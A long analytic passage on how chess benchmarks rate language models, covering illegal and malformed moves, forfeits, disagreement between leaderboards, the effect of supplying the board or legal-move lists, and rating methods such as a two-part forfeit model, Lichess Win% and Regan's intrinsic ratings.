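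ChessBench LLM's game log records how each game ended, so the exact number should be easy to find. Weak models forfeit often, as the ten games from 3 December 2025 showed. Stronger models mostly finish their games. Of the seven games listed for 2 December, five ended in checkmate, one in a draw by repetition and one in a forfeit. In one of the seven, Gemini 3 Pro lasted 44 moves against the engine Eubos, and neither side made an illegal move.

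#### Format errors and late errors

Some models lose points mainly because of how they write their moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models on choosing a move in individual positions. It counted malformed answers separately, then scored them all as illegal moves. Malformed answers made up 0.07% of GPT-4o's answers, 0.20% of GPT-3.5's and 14.4% of Claude Opus's, so this scoring could greatly raise Claude Opus's reported illegal move rate. GPT-3.5 rarely had trouble with the format, so its many illegal moves in other tests more likely come from mistakes in chess than in notation.

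Models also make more illegal or malformed moves late in the game. *Game Arena* counted how often a model had to retry after such a move, and found that retries were concentrated in the later stages and rose most sharply among the weaker models. A test that ends games early, through forfeits or a move limit, therefore misses some of the positions where illegal moves are most likely.

### Why the leaderboards disagree

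The same model can have very different ratings:

| Model | ChessBench LLM | Kaggle Game Arena | ChessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 (high), 2037 (medium) | 1315 | 1149 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2018 (medium) | 1343 | 1015 |
| GPT-5.5 | 378 to 523 (low to extra high) | 1245 | 1119 |

Yet another leaderboard had Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869 in April 2026, as Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded.

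The ratings differ partly because the scales have different starting points. ChessBench LLM's starting point depends on its anchors, and the one for Kaggle's November ranking depends on the weakest model in it. Kaggle's own scales also differ from each other. Grok 4 was rated 1395 on the August 2025 list of estimated human ratings, but *Game Arena* rates it 773 on an internal scale.

Changing a rating scale's starting point doesn't change the gaps between models, and some gaps are similar across leaderboards. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by 211 points on Kaggle and 247 on ChessBench LLM, and it leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 333 and 376. But Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.5 by only 30 points on ChessBench and 69 on Kaggle, compared with more than 1,500 on ChessBench LLM, and different starting points can't explain that discrepancy.

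Different rules on illegal moves may be the main reason. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 plays legal moves 97.6% of the time on ChessBench LLM. Under the site's two-strike rule, it should forfeit about a quarter of its 40-move games if illegal moves occur independently of each other. Kaggle's more lenient rule of August 2025 would make forfeits very rare at that rate.

A forfeit doesn't change the result if the model would have lost anyway, but against a much weaker opponent it turns an almost certain win into a loss. A model that forfeits a quarter of its games can score at most 75%. If its opponents all have the same rating, its own rating can't settle more than about 190 points above theirs, however good its moves are.

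GPT-5.5 seems to have been in this position. At medium effort it won 17 games, lost 16 and drew 8, and its rating of 464 has an interval of about ±116. Even 41 games against equally rated opponents would give an interval of about ±106, so most of its opponents must have had ratings close to its own, not far above the random mover's 400. In *LLM CHESS*, the random mover checkmated reasoning models in practically none of their games, so many of GPT-5.5's 16 losses were probably forfeits. It might have had a much higher rating if it had played stronger opponents.

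The results for Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort support this explanation. Its legal rate of 97.9% is almost the same as GPT-5.5's, but it won 22 of 27 games and has a rating of 1866. That rating would be hard to reach without beating some strong players. The site could test the explanation by having GPT-5.5 play the Maia networks and Eubos, or by recalculating the ratings without the forfeited games, although excluding those games would create other problems.

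Bhaskar and colleagues' results also suggest that ChessBench LLM underrates some OpenAI models. They rated the models against engines on a Lichess scale, so the two sets of ratings should be roughly comparable. The ratings nearly agree for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, at 2201 and 2178, but GPT-5.6 Sol has 2071 in their paper and 1587 on ChessBench LLM. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Novaknown lists 1822 from the same paper, while ChessBench LLM has 735 at high effort and 1585 at extra high. Each rating comes from a few dozen games at most, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 1,000 points.

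## What changes when the model is given the board or the legal moves?

A leaderboard records that a model lost, but usually not whether it misread the board, misapplied a rule or wrote its move in the wrong format. Testers can look for the cause by doing one of these tasks for the model, such as listing the legal moves, and playing again. If the model then does much better, difficulty with that task was probably one reason it lost.

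| Change | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Show the current position | Work out where the pieces are from the earlier moves |
| List the legal moves | Work out which moves the rules allow |
| Accept only a move as the answer | Choose and write other commands |
| Have a second model write the answer | Follow the required format |

These changes overlap. For example, a list of legal moves also shows the model how to write a move correctly, which can reduce malformed answers.

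### Simplifying the LLM CHESS protocol

Kolasani and colleagues tried several changes on two reasoning models set to low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini. The models played 30 games per setting against the random mover, nearly always as Black. Under the standard protocol, a model must use commands to request the board and the legal moves.

| Setting | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
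|---|---|---|
| Standard protocol | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board always shown | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Legal moves always listed | 93.3% | 68.3% |
| Both always shown, moving is the only command | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| Board in FEN instead of a drawing | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| Board in FEN, no legal moves available | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Standard protocol plus the earlier moves | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Standard protocol, model has White | 83.3% | 78.3% |

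o4-mini gained 23 points when moving was the only command. Fewer forfeits can't explain this, because o4-mini never lost through invalid commands or illegal moves in 74 games under the standard protocol. More than half of those games were draws, so the simpler protocol must have helped it turn draws into wins. One possible reason is that under the standard protocol, a model can choose a move without requesting the board. It would then have only a bare list of moves to choose from, since it has no record of the game either.

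Grok 3 Mini never forfeited in 52 games under the standard protocol either. Its 10-point gain could be due to chance, and it gained more from playing White.

Changing only the notation helped o4-mini almost as much as removing the commands. Its score rose to 95.0% when the harness replaced the standard drawing of the board, which uses chess symbols, with FEN. With a drawing made of ordinary letters, it scored 88.3%. Grok 3 Mini's score hardly changed with either. Testing with only the standard drawing would therefore have greatly underestimated o4-mini.

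Comparing the two FEN settings shows the effect of the legal moves. Without the legal moves, o4-mini fell from 95.0% to 86.7% and Grok 3 Mini from 63.3% to 36.7%. The paper's main text concludes that o4-mini did better without the legal moves, but it compares the FEN score to the score under the standard protocol, which shows the board as a drawing. The change in notation explains the apparent gain.

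o4-mini's drop of 8 points is within the range of chance for 30 games, but Grok 3 Mini's drop of 27 points is not. A score of 36.7% means that Grok 3 Mini lost eight more games than it won. Since the random mover almost never checkmates a reasoning model, most of those losses were probably forfeits.

Adding the earlier moves reduced blunders from 11.2% to 1.6% of o4-mini's moves and from 9.1% to 3.5% of Grok 3 Mini's, but o4-mini's score rose by only 3 points. A player can avoid blunders and still fail to checkmate before the move limit.

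### Letting another model write the answer

Format errors matter more for other models. Kolasani and colleagues found that 54 of 76 models had some games that ended abnormally. Of the models' mistakes, 62% were answers that the harness could not read as a command, and 38% were illegal moves. Some models also kept requesting the board and the legal moves until they ran out of exchanges. Claude 3 Haiku lost 27 of its 30 games by running out of exchanges, which can't happen under a protocol where the only command is to make a move.

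Kolasani and colleagues also paired strong models that often broke the protocol with a weaker one that followed it well. At each step, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini and either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro each proposed an answer. Another model read all three proposals and wrote the final answer. The paper names this model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.

| Reasoning model | Score alone | Score in the group |
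|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.9% | 78.9% |

Both groups finished every game without a forfeit. The wins must have come mainly from the reasoning models' proposals, because groups made up only of GPT-4.1-mini or only of Claude 3.5 Haiku also finished every game but won none. The choice of final writer still matters, because o4-mini at low effort commented on the quality of the proposals in this role instead of giving a command.

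The experiment also gives a rough idea of how well these models play when they don't forfeit. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79% in the 12 games it finished when playing alone, well above its group's 62.9%. The gap may exist because the games it forfeited were harder than average, or because the final writer sometimes chose a weaker proposal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% in the 23 games it finished when playing alone, close to its group's score.

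### Playing with and without a board

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play each other in four modes. The modes' names come from chess, but the games had no clocks.

| Mode | What the model sees | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | The position in FEN | Forbidden |
| Blitz | The position in FEN | Optional, for non-reasoning models |
| Standard | The position in FEN | Required, for reasoning models |
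| Blindfold | Only the moves so far, as a conversation | Allowed |

The tester can add a list of legal moves in any mode. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on the same 1,000 single positions in every mode. The next table shows how often each model chose a legal move without the list. The visible-board column uses Standard mode for the first four models and Blitz for the others.

| Model | Board shown | Moves only |
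|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% | 75.3% |

Being given the board helped all four reasoning models. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao tried to rebuild the position from the conversation, and their legal move rates nearly halved. When Liu and colleagues asked these two models to write out the resulting FEN for 100 positions, DeepSeek-R1 got 5 right and Doubao got 1. This test is stricter than playing a legal move, because a FEN must also have the right move number, which rarely affects legality. Many of the answers had this number wrong as well.

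Surprisingly, the other three models played legal moves at least as often without seeing the board. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B often moved the same piece again. In one example, GPT-4.1's bishop had gone from f1 to h3, and its next answer was h3 to e6. A model that does this will probably pick a starting square that holds one of its own pieces, even if it doesn't track the rest of the board. However, GPT-4.1 chose one of Stockfish's three best moves in only 20% of positions without the board, compared with 29% when it saw the board.

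Including the earlier moves in the prompt can help even when the model is given the board. In Blitz mode without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 chose legal moves 68.4% of the time from the FEN alone and 75.4% when the prompt also gave the game in PGN. When the prompt gave the same moves in UCI notation instead, the rate was only 70.2%. PGN is probably more common in the model's training data.

### The legal-move list in full games

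In ChessArena's games, a model could retry five times after a failed answer before it forfeited. The table gives unreadable answers and illegal moves as shares of all attempts.

| Model and mode | List | Unreadable | Illegal | Rating | Losses by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, Blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1776 | No losses |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, Blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% | 1472 | 9 of 9 |
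| GPT-4.1, Blitz | Yes | 5.0% | 1.6% | 1686 | 12 of 44 |
| GPT-4.1, Blitz | No | 9.8% | 18.4% | 1623 | 34 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Blitz | Yes | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1553 | 5 of 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Blitz | No | 1.4% | 40.8% | 1482 | 14 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Standard | Yes | 31.8% | 0.5% | 1819 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Standard | No | 38.5% | 9.2% | 1616 | 11 of 12 |
| o3, Standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 1948 | 6 of 13 |

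Qwen3-8B-Chess is a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for chess. Giving it a list of legal moves almost eliminated its illegal moves, and it lost none of its 16 games. Without the list, it forfeited nine of 16 games, after six moves on average.

o3 had a different problem. More than half of its answers were unreadable, but about 97% of the readable ones were legal. Liu and colleagues attribute the unreadable answers to poor instruction-following. However, o3 gave a legal move in 98.0% of the single positions, with the same kind of prompt. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave many unreadable answers in games but almost none in single positions. Something in the set-up of the games, such as the way the software handled long answers, may be responsible.

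Giving models a list of legal moves changes their ratings less than their illegal move rates. GPT-4.1 made illegal moves more than ten times as often without the list, but its rating was only 63 points lower. This is probably because many of its opponents had no list either. Of GPT-4.1's 67 wins without the list, 53 were by forfeit. When both players often make illegal moves, one of them still wins, so neither rating falls very far.

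The draw rate changed much more. GPT-4.1 drew 84 of 182 games with the list of legal moves and 1 of 106 without it. Most of its games without the list ended in a forfeit before they could reach a draw.

GPT-4.1's forfeits are further evidence that retries are not independent. Without the list, 28% of its attempts failed. If each attempt had failed independently at that rate, six in a row would have failed about once in 2,000 moves, but GPT-4.1 forfeited about once in 53 moves.

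The random mover won 91 of its 284 games in ChessArena, 87 of them by forfeit, which supports the earlier estimate that most of its wins on ChessBench LLM were forfeits. It was rated 1524 in ChessArena, above 13 of the other 36 entries.

ChessArena's illegal move rate fell from 5.4% of attempts in the first 40 moves to less than 2% after move 80, but Game Arena found more retries late in the game. The difference may arise because ChessArena pooled all its players. Players that often make illegal moves forfeit early, so most late moves come from players that rarely make them.

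### The Claude Opus result

The *ChessBench* analysis reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its legal move rate from 8% to 73%. It calls this the decisive test of its thesis that language models fail to keep track of the board. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the analysis after disputing a related claim about language models and chess. The result is hard to check because the analysis does not specify the version of Opus, the number of positions, the prompt or how malformed answers were treated.

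If the figures are right, the list removed 65 of every 92 failures, so the model was much better at picking a legal move from a list than at producing one itself. Like the coherence score, the result doesn't show whether the model lost track of the pieces or failed to work out their moves. The analysis acknowledges this, but its conclusion still attributes the failures to poor board tracking.

Format may also explain part of the gain. A rate of 8% is very low compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68.4% in ChessArena, and an earlier test found that 14.4% of a Claude Opus model's answers were malformed. A list of legal moves would help prevent malformed answers by showing the correct notation. With the list, the model only had to copy a move, so the 27% of answers that still failed can't be explained by an inability to work out which moves are legal.

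A list of legal moves can also raise the legal move rate without improving the model's chess. In ChessArena's single positions, Qwen3-8B, before its chess training, chose a legal move 9.8% of the time without the list and 96.2% with it. With the list, it chose a top-three move 13.4% of the time, about the same as the random mover's 14.8%, so it was probably just copying moves from the list. Finding out whether a model represents the board requires looking inside the network, as Karvonen did with linear probes.

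### Does the list also suggest good moves?

One objection to these experiments is that a list of legal moves does more than prevent illegal ones. It might draw the model's attention to good moves it would have missed, or leave so few options that a good move is easy to find. In a position with three or fewer legal moves, for example, every move on the list is in the top three. The list might also make the model play worse, if it picks a move from the list without analyzing the position.

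Comparing the quality of legal moves with and without the list can test this. Dividing the share of top-three moves by the share of legal moves in ChessArena's 1,000 positions gives these figures:

| Model | Top-three share of legal moves, with list | Without list |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 43% | 23% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 39% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 47% |
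| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% |

Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Doubao and Qwen3-235B a list of legal moves made almost no difference to the quality of the legal moves they played. The list seems mainly to have replaced illegal moves with legal ones of the models' usual quality. Qwen3-8B-Chess is the clearest case of a model playing better moves with the list. An example from its training includes a list, so it may have learned to depend on one.

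The figures without the list are probably somewhat too high, because they leave out the positions where the model made an illegal move, and those positions may be harder than the rest. This could explain some of the apparent improvement without the list for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. But even when illegal moves count as misses, these three models found slightly more top-three moves without the list. The differences are about 3 percentage points each, small enough to be due to chance.

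Chess puzzles give stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues used 1,008 puzzles from Lichess and counted one as solved only if the model found every move. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2% with the list of legal moves and 15.9% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.0% with it and 19.9% without it. These differences are too large to be chance, so the list made both models worse at puzzles. Most of the other models did slightly worse without the list, but Qwen3-8B-Chess fell from 10.5% to 3.4%.

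Liu and colleagues suggest that models often skip analysis when they are given a list of legal moves. In their example, Qwen3-235B plays White in a Sicilian Defence, and Black has captured a pawn on d4. With the list, the model immediately pushes its king's pawn. Without it, the model compares five moves and develops a bishop, which Liu and colleagues consider better.

The longer analysis was still poor. It rejected the normal move, recapturing on d4 with the knight, on the mistaken grounds that Black's queen could take the knight. Black's own pawn on d6 blocks the queen. The example supports the idea that a list of legal moves can shorten a model's reasoning, but it also shows that a model can misread a position it has been given.

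A list of legal moves changes the task in different ways for different models. Testers who provide one should also report results without it, especially if they want to compare playing strength.

### Asking about rules, positions and moves separately

Testers can also ask about each ability directly, without having the model play a game. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *CHESSQA*, wrote 3,500 questions in five categories, which run from the basic rules to choosing the best comment on a position. Three groups of questions are especially useful for explaining illegal moves and weak play:

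- Some questions give a position in FEN and ask which pieces are on the board, or which moves a piece can legally make. The model doesn't have to remember anything.
- Others give a position and a series of 1 to 15 moves, and ask for the resulting FEN. They test whether the model can track the board.
- The tactics questions ask for the first move of a Lichess puzzle, which tests move choice.

A model that can list legal moves but can't update the board after 15 moves would probably benefit from seeing the position. One that does both well but fails the puzzles needs to choose better moves. Wen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in all five categories.

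Some of the questions treat a piece pinned to its own king as unable to control other squares. In real chess, a pinned piece still controls squares, and the enemy king may not move onto them, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

ChessArena includes a smaller test of the same kind. The model is given a FEN and a square, and must name the piece on that square and its legal moves. Some of the 200 questions are about empty squares or the opponent's pieces, which have no legal moves. The table compares the results with those for choosing a move, where neither test provided a list of legal moves.

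| Model | Correct piece | Listed moves that were legal | Chosen moves that were legal | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 100% | 99.9% | 90.7% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 7.1% |
| o3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 71.6% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 64.2% | 7.1% |

Knowing the rules is not enough to play well. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as o3 on tasks about pieces and their moves, but o3 solved eight times as many puzzles.

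DeepSeek-R1 also chose an illegal move in about one position in six, although it almost never listed one when asked for a particular piece's moves. Liu and colleagues say this happens because a player must check the moves of every piece, so errors accumulate. But a player only has to check the move it is about to make. DeepSeek-R1 may be able to make this check but not be doing so. A tester could find out by asking it to list the legal moves of its chosen piece before it answers.

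## How can playing strength be measured apart from illegal moves?

Giving models a list of legal moves prevents most illegal ones, but it also changes how some models choose their moves. Testers can instead leave the games unchanged and separate illegal moves from weak play when they analyze the results.

### Rating only the games without illegal moves

The simplest method is to rate only the games in which the model gave no illegal or malformed answer. *Debunking the Chessboard* rates GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1743 this way, based on 369 games against Stockfish in which the model scored 142 points, or 38.5%. If the 70 excluded games count as losses, the rating is 1696.

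The difference of 47 points hides a much larger one for the games with Black:

| Colour | Games without a failed answer | All games | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1743 | 1696 | 47 |
| White | 1725 | 1715 | 10 |
| Black | 1809 | 1671 | 138 |

In the games without a failed answer, the model seems to play 84 points better with Black than with White. This is implausible because White has the advantage of moving first. With all games included, it does 44 points better with White.

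The model played Black in 59 of the 70 failed games. In most of these it answered "1-0", mainly in lost positions. Leaving out these games removes losses that were about to happen anyway, so the rating goes up. This is selection bias, because the remaining games are not typical of the games the model started.

Testers can reduce the bias by handling failed games according to how they failed. Counting the 53 answers of "1-0" or "1-" as losses and excluding only the other 17 failed games gives 142 points from 422 games, a rating of about 1712.

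The bias can also make a model look weaker. Against the random mover, most of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's failures were unfinished promotions, so leaving out these games mostly removes wins.

Game length can bias a rating based only on games without illegal moves, even if such moves are equally likely in every position. Suppose a model makes an illegal move on 1% of its turns, loses half of its games in 20 moves and wins the other half in 60. About 82% of the losses finish without an illegal move, but only 55% of the wins do. The model's true score is 50%, but its score in the games without an illegal move is 40%, which makes its rating 70 points too low.

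### A two-part model of the score

Instead of leaving out the forfeits, a tester can include them in the formula. Let f be the share of games that the model forfeits, and assume that a forfeit is equally likely whether the model would have won or lost. The model's expected score against an opponent rated Ri is then

```
score = (1 − f) × E(R − Ri)
```

Here R is the model's playing strength and E is the usual Elo expected score. Since E is always below 1, the score cannot exceed 1 − f, however weak the opponent is.

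The ordinary Elo calculation ignores f, so it gives a different rating for each opponent. To see by how much, let o be the odds E/(1 − E) that the model would have if it never forfeited. The odds that correspond to its actual score are

```
(1 − f) × o / (1 + f × o)
```

Against a much stronger opponent, o is close to 0 and the denominator is close to 1, so forfeits multiply the odds by 1 − f. This lowers the rating by a fixed amount, 400 × log10(1/(1 − f)). Against a much weaker opponent, o is very large and the odds approach (1 − f)/f. The model's rating then stays within a fixed distance of the opponent's, no matter how well the model plays.

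For example, suppose a model has a playing strength of 1300 and forfeits 30% of its games:

| Opponent's rating | Score without forfeits | Actual score | Rating from the actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.0% | 69.3% | 641 |
| 900 | 90.9% | 63.6% | 997 |
| 1300 | 50.0% | 35.0% | 1192 |
| 1700 | 9.1% | 6.4% | 1233 |
| 2100 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1238 |

The same player could get a rating from 641 to 1238, depending on who it plays. Forfeits lower its rating by 62 points against the strongest opponent and by 659 against the weakest.

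In Acher's tests, forfeits lowered GPT-4's estimated rating much more against a random mover than against Stockfish. GPT-4 forfeited nearly a third of its games against each opponent. Against the random mover, it scored 99.15% in the 59 games without a failed answer, which puts it 827 points above its opponent. Over all 85 games it scored 68.8%, which puts it only 138 points above, so the forfeits lowered the estimate by 689 points. Against Stockfish, it scored 7.0% without the failed games and 4.8% with them, and Acher's two ratings are only 66 points apart. A forfeit against Stockfish rarely changed the result, because GPT-4 lost nearly all of those games anyway.

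The figure of 827 is very uncertain because GPT-4 won all but one of those 59 games and drew the other. A second draw in place of a win would have lowered it to 705. The figure of 138 has a much smaller random error, but it mostly measures how often GPT-4 forfeits.

The two-part model does not remove selection bias. Dividing the score in all games by 1 − f gives the score in the games without a forfeit, so against a single opponent the model's R equals the rating from those games alone. The two-part model's advantage is that it predicts results against other opponents, which testers can check.

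### Does the rating rise with the opponent's strength?

If forfeits hold down a model's score, the rating calculated from its games against a single opponent should be higher for stronger opponents. Kolasani and colleagues list the scores of OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, at high effort, against several levels of the engine Dragon. The ratings below come from each level's score alone, with the 35 points for playing Black added:

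| Dragon level | Assumed rating | o3's score | o3's rating | Grok 3 Mini's score | Grok 3 Mini's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | 546 | 51.5% | 296 |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7% | 580 | 48.5% | 400 |
| 3 | 500 | 75.8% | 733 | 41.2% | 473 |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2% | 792 | 38.2% | 577 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 948 | 25.0% | 594 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 808 | – | – |

o3's rating rises by about 400 points from level 1 to level 5, then falls somewhat at level 10. The two-part model fits these scores well. With a forfeit rate of 20% and a playing strength of about 1,010, it predicts 79%, 78%, 75%, 71%, 63% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the remaining differences.

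However, o3 probably did not forfeit 20% of these games. It forfeited none of its 41 games against the random mover under the same protocol, which would happen only about once in 10,000 times if its forfeit rate were 20%. Kolasani and colleagues also recorded no timeouts in its games against Dragon. Grok 3 Mini, whose rating rises by 300 points from level 1 to level 5, also forfeited none of its 44 games against the random mover.

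A better explanation, which Kaufman's account of Dragon pointed to, is that the engine's lower levels are closer together in strength than their labels suggest. Levels 1 and 5 are labeled 500 points apart, but the drop in o3's score between them corresponds to a gap of about 100 points, and the drop in Grok 3 Mini's to about 200. Each estimate has a margin of about 200 points, so even the upper ends of both ranges are below 500.

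Draws may also affect the scores. Grok 3 Mini drew 27% of its games against the random mover, often because the game reached the move limit. A model that fails to finish off won games cannot get a perfect score even against the weakest opponent, and each such draw loses it half as many points as a forfeit would.

A proper test of the two-part model needs a player that forfeits games. Only o3-mini at low effort had a substantial forfeit rate and played both the random mover and Dragon's level 1. It forfeited 16 of its 56 games against the random mover, scoring 37.5% overall and 52.5% in the other 40 games. If the random mover's rating is taken as −122, the two-part model predicts that o3-mini would score 8% against Dragon's level 1, while the ordinary formula predicts 7%. It actually scored 10.6% in 33 games, which is consistent with both. Distinguishing such close predictions would take about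 a thousand games, so a better test would use opponents for which the predictions differ more.

### When forfeits depend on the game

The two-part model assumes that the chance of a forfeit does not depend on the opponent or on how the game is going. GPT-4's similar forfeit rates against two very different opponents support this, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is a clear exception. It failed in a larger share of its games against the random mover than against Stockfish, even though those games were much shorter. Its random-mover games without a failed answer averaged 14 moves, while its Stockfish games averaged 50. If the failed games were about as long as the others, it failed roughly six times as often per move against the random mover as against Stockfish.

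Forfeits also depend on the position when a model answers "1-0" instead of giving a move in lost positions, or writes incomplete promotion moves in won ones. Difficult positions may cause both illegal moves and bad legal ones. If so, games without an illegal move contain fewer difficult positions than usual, and an estimate based only on those games overstates the model's strength.

One remedy is to have an engine evaluate the position when the model forfeits and estimate what the model would have scored from there. This requires converting the evaluation to an expected score, which is also the first step in judging single moves.

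### Scoring single moves

An engine can evaluate each of the dozens of moves in a game, which provides more data than the game's single result. Engines evaluate positions in centipawns, where 100 centipawns is about the value of a pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the evaluation after the best move minus the evaluation after the move played.

Centipawn loss is a poor measure by itself. Lichess points out that losing 300 centipawns in an equal position is a major blunder, but makes almost no difference in a position that is already won or lost. The site therefore converts evaluations into winning chances, using a formula that it fitted to games between players rated 2300:

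```
Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)
```

An evaluation of 0 centipawns gives a win probability of 50%. A player who drops from 0 to −300 falls to 25%, a loss of 25 percentage points. The same 300-centipawn drop from +1000 to +700 lowers the probability from 97.5% to 93%, a loss of less than 5 points.

This formula also gives a rough value for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's "1-0" games. Of the 48 positions that Acher examined, the 19 forced checkmates were worth nothing to the model, and the 25 in which White was more than five pawns ahead were worth at most 0.14 points each. If the 4 unclear positions count as half a point each, the model could have expected at most about 5.4 points from the 48 games, or 11%. Leaving the games out assumes that it would have scored 38% in them, as it did in its other games. Counting them as losses is much closer to 11%, and giving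 the model the 5.4 points would raise its rating by only about 10. The weakened Stockfish might have failed to win these positions more often than a player rated 2300 would, but probably not often enough to change this conclusion.

#### Blunders and best moves

Besides blunders, which reduce Win% by at least 30 points, Kolasani and colleagues count mistakes, from 20 points, and inaccuracies, from 10. They also report how often a model chose the best move according to Stockfish:

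| Model | Blunders | Mistakes | Inaccuracies | Best moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3% | 8.7% | 13.4% | 4.1% |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 11.2% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 10.8% |
| o4-mini (medium effort) | 4.2% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 19.5% |

These figures show a difference in playing strength that forfeits cannot explain. GPT-4.1-mini found the best move no more often than a random player would. In ChessArena, the random player picked one of the three best moves 14.8% of the time, so it should pick the best one about 5% of the time.

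*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests how well language models comment on chess moves, uses nearly the same cutoffs and attributes them to Lichess. But with these cutoffs, losing 300 centipawns in an equal position counts as only a mistake, while Lichess describes it as a major blunder. The cutoffs may be meant for a scale from −1 to 1, on which a drop of 0.3 equals 15 percentage points. If so, both papers count fewer blunders than Lichess would. *Hallucinations on the Board* also leaves out 60 of its 325 positions because the move was an inaccuracy, explaining that human annotators often disagree with the engine about such moves.

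#### What these measures leave out

Move-quality measures normally cover only the legal moves a model ends up playing. If a model makes an illegal move and then plays a good one on its second attempt, its average centipawn loss is the same as if it had played the good move first. This helps separate illegal moves from weak ones, but a low blunder rate therefore doesn't show that a model can complete a game.

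Some measures combine illegal moves and weak play in a single score. Liu and colleagues calculate a "move advantage rate", which compares the winning chances after a model's move with the average over all legal moves. A random mover should score about 0. An illegal move counts as having no winning chances, so it scores −1. If 28% of a model's answers are illegal and its legal moves are 30% better than average, its move advantage rate is about −0.06. The model would seem to play worse than a random mover, even though its legal moves are better.

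Move quality also depends on the positions a player reaches. Lichess warns that accuracy tends to be high against weak opponents and in lopsided positions, where most moves hardly change the winning chances. Stronger players often face harder positions because they put each other under more pressure. The 4.2% blunder rate for o4-mini comes from games against an opponent that moves at random, so it isn't comparable to the rate for a person playing other people.

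Kolasani and colleagues also give every forced checkmate a value of 1000 centipawns, whether it takes two moves or twenty. A model could keep a forced mate available for fifty moves, never play it, and show no loss. This may partly explain why showing o4-mini the earlier moves reduced its blunders so much but hardly changed its score.

*ChessBench* publishes accuracy separately from its rating and its coherence score. o3 ranks third for accuracy, at 0.703, and fifth for coherence, at 0.716, but is not among the top five by rating. Good moves combined with frequent forfeits could produce this pattern. Accuracy and coherence are on different scales, so accuracies of 0.66 to 0.74 don't support the analysis's claim that move quality is not what holds the models back. On Lichess's accuracy scale, a move that reduces Win% by 10 points still gets 64%.

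Averages also don't show when errors happen. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) shows that two players can have the same average centipawn loss and the same share of best moves even though one errs in difficult positions and the other in easy ones. Its method uses the order of events to detect cheating, but the problem applies to language models as well. A model that plays 15 moves of a memorised opening perfectly and then plays badly can have the same average as one that plays evenly throughout. Reporting move quality by stage of the game would reveal the difference.

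### Intrinsic ratings

An intrinsic rating converts move quality into an Elo rating without using any game results. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) developed the method for human players, partly to find out whether top players' ratings had inflated over the decades. They found little or no inflation.

Their method estimates how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each legal move. An engine first evaluates the legal moves, up to 50 per position. For each move i, the method then calculates δi, how much worse the move is than the best one. Differences count for less when one side is far ahead, because people are less careful with small advantages then. Two numbers describe the player. The sensitivity s measures how well the player notices small differences, with lower values meaning greater skill. The consistency c measures how reliably the player avoids bad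 moves. They determine the probability pi of each move, where p0 is the probability of the best one:

```
yi = exp(−(δi / s)^c)
pi = p0^(1/yi),   with all pi adding up to 1
```

Suppose an equal position has only two legal moves, and one of them loses three pawns. The scaled difference is ln 4, or 1.39. For players rated 2700, Regan and Haworth fitted s = 0.078 and c = 0.503, which give the bad move a probability of about 4%. For players rated 1600, they fitted s = 0.165 and c = 0.431, which give about 15%.

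Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, explains how to get from a set of games to a rating:

1. Find the values of s and c that best match the player's moves.
2. Use them to predict the average error that such a player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games.
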